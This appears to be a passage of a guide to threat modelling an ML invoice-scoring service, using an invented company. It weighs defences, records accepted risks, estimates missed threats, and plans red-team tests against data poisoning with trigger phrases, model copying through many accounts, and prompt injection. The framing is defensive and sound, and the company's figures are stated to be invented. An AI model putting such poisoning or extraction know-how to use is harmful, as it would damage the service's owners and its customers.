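A team that evaluates each threat separately will undervalue defences that work against several. Provenance records also help the company find a supplier's careless mistakes and a customer's false corrections, neither of which is in the calculation. Sending the hosted model a short list of reasons instead of the invoice protects against both a breach at the provider and prompt injection.

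Account linking looks better on this basis because it could also catch an attacker who spreads expensive requests over many accounts. If it halved the losses from cost attacks, it would save another $35,000 at the midpoint, for a total of $195,000. That is still $5,000 less than its price, but the estimates are too rough for that difference to matter, and linking would also reduce false corrections.

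The opposite mistake is to add up the savings from defences that prevent the same loss. Suppose that giving suppliers fewer invoices would halve breach losses on its own. If the team had already narrowed the keys, giving suppliers fewer invoices would halve only the remaining losses, saving another $0.15M at the midpoint instead of $0.30M. The order of purchase therefore matters, and the team should recalculate the remaining savings after each purchase.

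### Defences that the company can undo

When the company is unsure how much a defence will help, it should prefer one it can reverse. Microsoft's 2026 post mentions limiting request rates, withdrawing access and switching off features as responses a system can make automatically. If a rate limit blocks an honest customer, the company can lift it within minutes. Holding suspicious corrections out of the training set is also easy to reverse, but deleting them is not. Ending reseller B's contract may be the hardest to undo, because B could sell its invoices to a competitor.

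Reversible defences also allow cheap experiments. Before spending $200,000 on account linking, the company could pay someone $20,000 to group three months of accounts by payment card and look for signs of copying. Finding a large group would support a higher estimate of the probability of copying and perhaps justify the full system. Finding nothing would lower the estimate only a little, because a careful copier would use different cards.

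A new service should start with rounded scores and add detail when customers show that they need it, because the company can't take back detailed scores it has already returned.

### When to refuse a feature

Microsoft advises teams to rethink any feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, instead of accepting the risk by default. It also suggests deciding early which actions a system must never take.

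The invoice company could refuse a feature if one hostile input could cause an irreversible loss of more than $5M, or if the expected loss after all defences exceeded what the feature earned. The company should set these limits before anyone proposes a feature, since agreeing on them will be harder once a large customer is waiting.

Suppose customers ask for the hosted model to release payments automatically. It would handle 200,000 payments a month. If one in 1,000 came from a hostile invoice and 0.5% of those got past the defences, the model would release one false payment a month. At $30,000 each, customers would lose $360,000 a year. If the feature earned $300,000 a year, the company would refuse the request.

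A refusal can be partial. For example, the company might release payments automatically to bank accounts that a customer has paid before, and require a person to approve any new account. If that stopped nine out of ten false payments, the expected loss would fall to $36,000, and the feature would pass the second threshold. To pass the first, it would also need a cap on each payment and a limit on how many payments the model can release before someone checks them.

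### Recording an accepted risk

After the company has chosen its defences, the residual risk needs a written record. Microsoft describes residual risk in AI systems as an expected property, not an engineering failure. But an expected risk can easily become a forgotten one, especially if the people who accepted it leave. If the company decides against account linking for now, its record might look like this:

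| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer copies the scoring model through many accounts |
| Estimate | 20–60% a year, $1M loss; the range comes from three staff estimates |
| Defences in place | Rounded scores, company checks on new customers |
| Defence rejected | Account linking, $200,000 a year; breaks even at a 50% chance |
| Response if it happens | Limit the group of accounts, ask for proof of identity, call the lawyer |
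| Owner | Head of product |
| Accepted on | 1 February 2027 |
| Expires on | 1 August 2027, or earlier if the facts behind the estimate change |

Each accepted risk should have one owner, with the authority to pay for the defence. An engineer who can't approve a $200,000 defence shouldn't be the one to accept the risk of going without it, and members of a committee can easily assume that someone else is watching the risk. When the acceptance expires, the owner has to renew it or act, so the risk doesn't stay accepted by default.

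The record should include the estimate's range and source. The midpoint of $0.40M alone would look more certain than it is, and a successor could not tell whether it came from logs, an experiment or a guess. The record should also include the rejected defence, because its price may fall.

Someone should also add up the accepted risks. At the midpoints, the four threats cost $1.62M a year without new defences. The supplier keys and the provenance records reduce the total to about $1.16M. Each owner may find their own share tolerable, but the chief executive should see the total and the $20M that a single backdoor could still cost.

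## How to test a threat model and when to redo it

Shostack's fourth question, *Did we do a good job?*, covers the threats nobody thought of as well as the ones on the list. A year without incidents doesn't answer it, because severe flaws can stay hidden for years when no attacker has looked for them (Kohnfelder and Shostack, *Publish Your Threat Models!*, 2025). The invented invoice company can get better evidence by comparing two teams' work and testing its written assumptions. All the company's figures in this section are invented.

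### How many threats two teams missed

Suppose two teams analyse the same diagram without talking to each other. One finds 30 threats, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, so together they have found 36 different threats. The team with 30 found 18 of the other team's 24, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the threats that exist, then 30 is 75% of the total:

```
estimated total = 30 * 24 / 18 = 40
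```

About four threats are therefore missing from both lists. Biologists use this formula to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in the next catch are marked. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers adapted the formula by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

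The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. A shared checklist undermines both assumptions. Suppose 60 threats exist and the checklist covers half of them. Each team finds 80% of the threats on the checklist and 20% of the others, which makes 30 in all. On average, both teams find about 20 of the same threats, nearly all of them from the checklist. The formula then gives a total of about 44. The teams have found about 40 between them, so the formula implies that four or five threats are missing, when about 20 are.

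Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three AI-specific threat-modelling methods to a smaller company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's language-model list, nine of whose ten categories applied. Two of the methods found threats in the same four categories. If each category counts as one threat, the formula estimates a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, as if nothing were missing. Yet none of the three methods found threats in five categories, including supply-chain weaknesses.

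The invoice company's teams should therefore start from different places. One could apply STRIDE to the diagram while the other works through the ways each asset could fail. But if the teams look for entirely different kinds of threat, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. If nobody notices that three pairs of differently worded entries describe the same threats, the overlap falls from 18 to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. Before counting, someone should remove vague entries and match those that describe the same threat.

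Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on requirements documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected in 1994 and 1995. The estimates were usually too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the formulas that allowed for some defects being harder to find had a median error of 5–16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report that the method underestimates the faults left in software (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). Threats are harder to count than defects, because one analyst may list as three threats what another lists as one.

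The company should read its result as "at least 40". If it has four suitable people, it can ask each to list threats alone before they meet. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimate called the jackknife when there are four inspectors. Its simplest form adds three-quarters of the number of threats that only one person found to the total number of different threats. If the four lists contain 36 different threats and 12 of them appear only once, the estimate is 36 + 9 = 45.

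The 18 threats that only one of the two teams found are a better guide than any of these formulas, because the company can ask why the other team missed each one. The formulas don't identify the missing threats or measure how serious they are.

### Three tests of the written assumptions

A threat model also depends on assumptions, such as that existing checks would detect an unusual batch of data. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* that threat modelling addresses the impact of an attack, while red teaming helps to assess its likelihood. More precisely, a red team shows how likely an attack is to work if someone tries it.

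**Marked records in a supplier's file.** The company plants 60 harmless fake invoices in reseller B's monthly delivery. Twenty share an odd phrase, 20 have totals in the wrong currency, and 20 are copies of real invoices with new dates. One person outside the checking team keeps the list. The training program will not start while any marked invoice is still in the store, so one left there by mistake can't affect the model.

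If the checks catch 18 of the currency errors, five of the odd phrases and none of the copies, they are much better at finding mistakes than at finding attacks. To test the whole route, B should add the invoices before it signs the file. If the company adds them itself, it must do so after checking the signature, so this tests only the content checks.

The catch rate probably overstates how well the checks work. Briand and colleagues trace the idea of planting faults to a 1972 proposal for testing software, and cite the later objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. The planted records test only the company's own checks, unlike marked credentials, which reveal a leak at a supplier.

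The company trains a test model on invoices it is willing to expose and puts the model behind an API with the usual limits. It then gives a contractor written permission, 20 accounts and a month to copy it. The company doesn't use its real model because a successful attempt would leave the contractor with a valuable copy.

Before the test, the company defines success, for example as a copy whose scores are within 0.05 of the original's on 90% of new invoices. The contractor reports how close the copy is after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. Repeating the test with scores rounded to one decimal place would show how much the rounding protects the model. Kumar and colleagues recommend running harmful attacks deliberately and checking that they can be traced through the logs, so the company should also ask its staff to find the 20 accounts. If the contractor fails, an attacker with more skill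 or a larger budget might still succeed.

In a timed drill, the company cuts off reseller B and retrains a model without that reseller's data. Most of the staff get no warning. The drill runs on a copy of the system, so customers see no change.

| Step | Planned time | Time in the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke B's upload key | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Find and remove B's 600,000 invoices | 2 hours | 19 hours |
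| Retrain on the other 1,400,000 | 30 hours | 31 hours |
| Evaluate the new model | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Approve the release | 2 hours | 5 hours |

The total is about 75 hours instead of 42. The search took so long because 40,000 invoices had lost their source identifier when an engineer removed duplicates. Evaluation was slow because many of the test invoices also came from B. The company could not have found either problem by discussing the plan. The company also learns how much fraud the model misses without B's data, and can decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

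A discussion exercise is still useful for decisions that involve lawyers and customers. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) recommends such exercises because breach-reporting laws generally apply when someone obtains personal data, and a poisoned model may expose none. The company's staff should practise deciding whom to tell and check whether each supplier has to help with an investigation, since Legal 500 warns that an AI vendor's contract may not mention this.

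### How long a poisoned release could stay live

The drill also supplies a number for this calculation:

```
days live = days from release to discovery + days to replace the model
```

If the bad records stay in the store, each monthly retraining uses them again, so the effect can last longer than a month. The table assumes 30-day months and a first poisoned release on day 0.

| Discovery | Response | Days live |
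|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Return to last month's model, which takes a day | 11 |
| Day 10 | Remove the records and wait for the next scheduled release | 30 |
| Day 100 | Return to the last clean model, which takes a day | 101 |
| Day 100 | Retrain without B, which takes three days, because no clean model remains | 103 |
| Never | None | No limit |

By day 100 the company has made four poisoned releases, on days 0, 30, 60 and 90. It needs to restore the version before those, so it must keep at least five versions, including the current one. The restored model won't detect frauds that appeared in the past few months.

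A quick response saves 19 days if the company discovers the poisoned data on day 10, but discovering it late matters more than how quickly the company responds. Legal 500 says that poisoning may happen weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour. The company would therefore gain more from searching the data for repeated phrases every month than from shortening the drill by a day.

In 101 days the service scores about 101 million invoices. Once the company knows the trigger, it can search the request log for invoices that contained it and warn the customers who received them. If it deletes log entries after 90 days, it can't check the first 11 days.

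### Events that should reopen the model

Some changes to the system can immediately make a threat model wrong. The company should list the events that should prompt a review and, for each one, name the person who will hear about it first.

| Event | What to reconsider | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | Its share of the data or labels, and what its login can reach | Purchasing |
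| A supplier's new subcontractor | Who now holds the invoices, and whether the contract covers them | Purchasing, if the contract requires notice |
| A new output field, such as the three main reasons for a score | How much faster a customer could copy or mislead the model | Product manager |
| A new endpoint, such as customer fine-tuning | Whose scores an outsider could change | Engineering |
| A new base model | What attackers know about it, and every test run on the old one | Data science |
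| A published attack | Whether anyone at the twelve crossings has the access it needs | Security |
| An incident elsewhere | Whether the company uses the same supplier, library or design | Security |

Most of these events affect only a few rows of the entry-point table, so the team can usually review only those rows. A new base model affects more because it invalidates earlier measurements, such as the number of false corrections needed to lower a score. A published attack may take only an hour to assess. If the attack requires access to the weights and no outsider has it, the team can record that as the reason for ruling it out.

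Revising one row often reveals a gap elsewhere. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), refining a threat model usually exposes elements missing from the diagram, and having to redraw it doesn't mean the first attempt was bad. The company should also review the whole model every six months, because a supplier may hire a subcontractor without telling anyone.

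### What organisations actually do

Kumar and colleagues, most of whom worked in or close to Microsoft's security teams, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

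When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and none chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against manipulation. The LiteLLM and Fireworks breaches suggest that they overlooked a real risk. The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

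Quality control was also informal. Most participants interviewed for *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), which concerned systems that control physical equipment, said that quality depended on the experts' skill and thoroughness. Few had a technique for checking it, though one used peer review and another held reviews at project milestones.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 are mostly small and don't repeat Kumar and colleagues' questions, so they can't show how much has changed. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports industry interviews in which participants said they could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because their own vendors had given them no such assurance. One participant criticised ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, for assessing a system at a single point in time. Another said customers had become more interested in security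 but the company's systems hadn't changed.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The difference may mean little, because the sample was small and both p-values were close to the usual threshold of 0.05 (0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for machine learning).

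Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers at the email-processing company to judge the three methods. The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information, and one admitted that the team would not have caught leaks through cloud APIs on its own. Before adopting a method, they wanted templates, brief training, clear ownership and a link to their existing ticketing system. They had read a report on the methods but had not tried them, so their answers show what appealed to them but not whether they would keep using a method.

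### Tools that draft the threat model

In the same survey, the developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest, the only method of the three with its own software. It uses catalogues such as ATLAS to suggest threats, but it found none in the supply-chain category.

Newer tools use language models to write the analysis. *AegisShield* (2025) describes current practice as often improvised and heavily dependent on the modeller's expertise, and aims to make threat modelling accessible to more people. *PriMod4AI* (2026) looks for privacy threats across an AI system's life.

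Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan a tool to keep threat models up to date. It would collect design documents and earlier threat models, generate a new version whenever someone adds a component, and give each version a health score. People would review each new version at their next meeting. The researchers expect several difficulties. The language model may lose some of the documents if they are too long for it. They also cite evidence that language models are biased toward text written by other language models, so the tool could give its own old output more weight than the engineers' notes.

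The invoice company can test such a tool by treating it as a third team. It should count the valid threats that only the tool found, the invalid threats the tool reported, and the hours staff spent sorting the two. It shouldn't put two runs of the same tool into the two-team formula, because both would have the same gaps. A tool that uses the same OWASP list as the staff also shares some of their gaps.

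Sending the diagram and the list of weaknesses to a hosted tool also creates a new entry point, because the provider would hold a description of every defence the company has decided not to buy.

### Who should be in the room, and what they should ask for

Zhang and colleagues propose security duties for eight roles, from the business stakeholder who sets the strategy to a specialist who tests the running system and responds to incidents. At a small company, three or four people may cover all eight.

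The invoice company should invite people to the review who can contradict whoever wrote the threat model. Someone from customer support knows which false alarms annoy customers, and the buyer who deals with reseller B knows what B refuses to disclose. The head of product must attend if the review covers a risk he accepted. The chair should be someone who neither built the system nor runs its defences.

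The reviewer should ask for records instead of assurances:

- the two teams' original lists, before anyone merged them
- each threat statement with the date and result of its test, including failed tests
- the clock times from the last drill
- the accepted risks, with their owners and expiry dates
- a log of the events that reopened the model and what changed each time
- one threat that led the company to alter a design

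The last item matters because a threat model that has never changed anything may be only paperwork. Microsoft adds that a system should log its prompts and context, record which tool or data source led to each action, and keep an audit trail for investigators. The reviewer can test these records by choosing an explanation from last month and asking staff to find the exact text that produced it.

Suppliers' records are harder to get. Kohnfelder and Shostack want technology providers to publish their threat models, so that customers can see which threats the designers expected and which they left to the customer. If a published model omits an obvious threat, the supplier may have neglected security. They argue for the practice without testing it, but they cite precedents from Apple, Google and Meta, and Australian guidance that buyers of industrial systems should ask for a full threat model.

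To the objection that publishing threat models helps attackers, Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that a sound design should not depend on secrecy, and that if disclosure feels dangerous, the supplier probably has a flaw to fix. This is less convincing for fraud detection. If a fraudster knew that the invoice company investigates any business with more than five corrections, they would send only five to avoid investigation. Kohnfelder and Shostack do allow suppliers to remove confidential details, so the company could disclose that a limit exists without giving the number.
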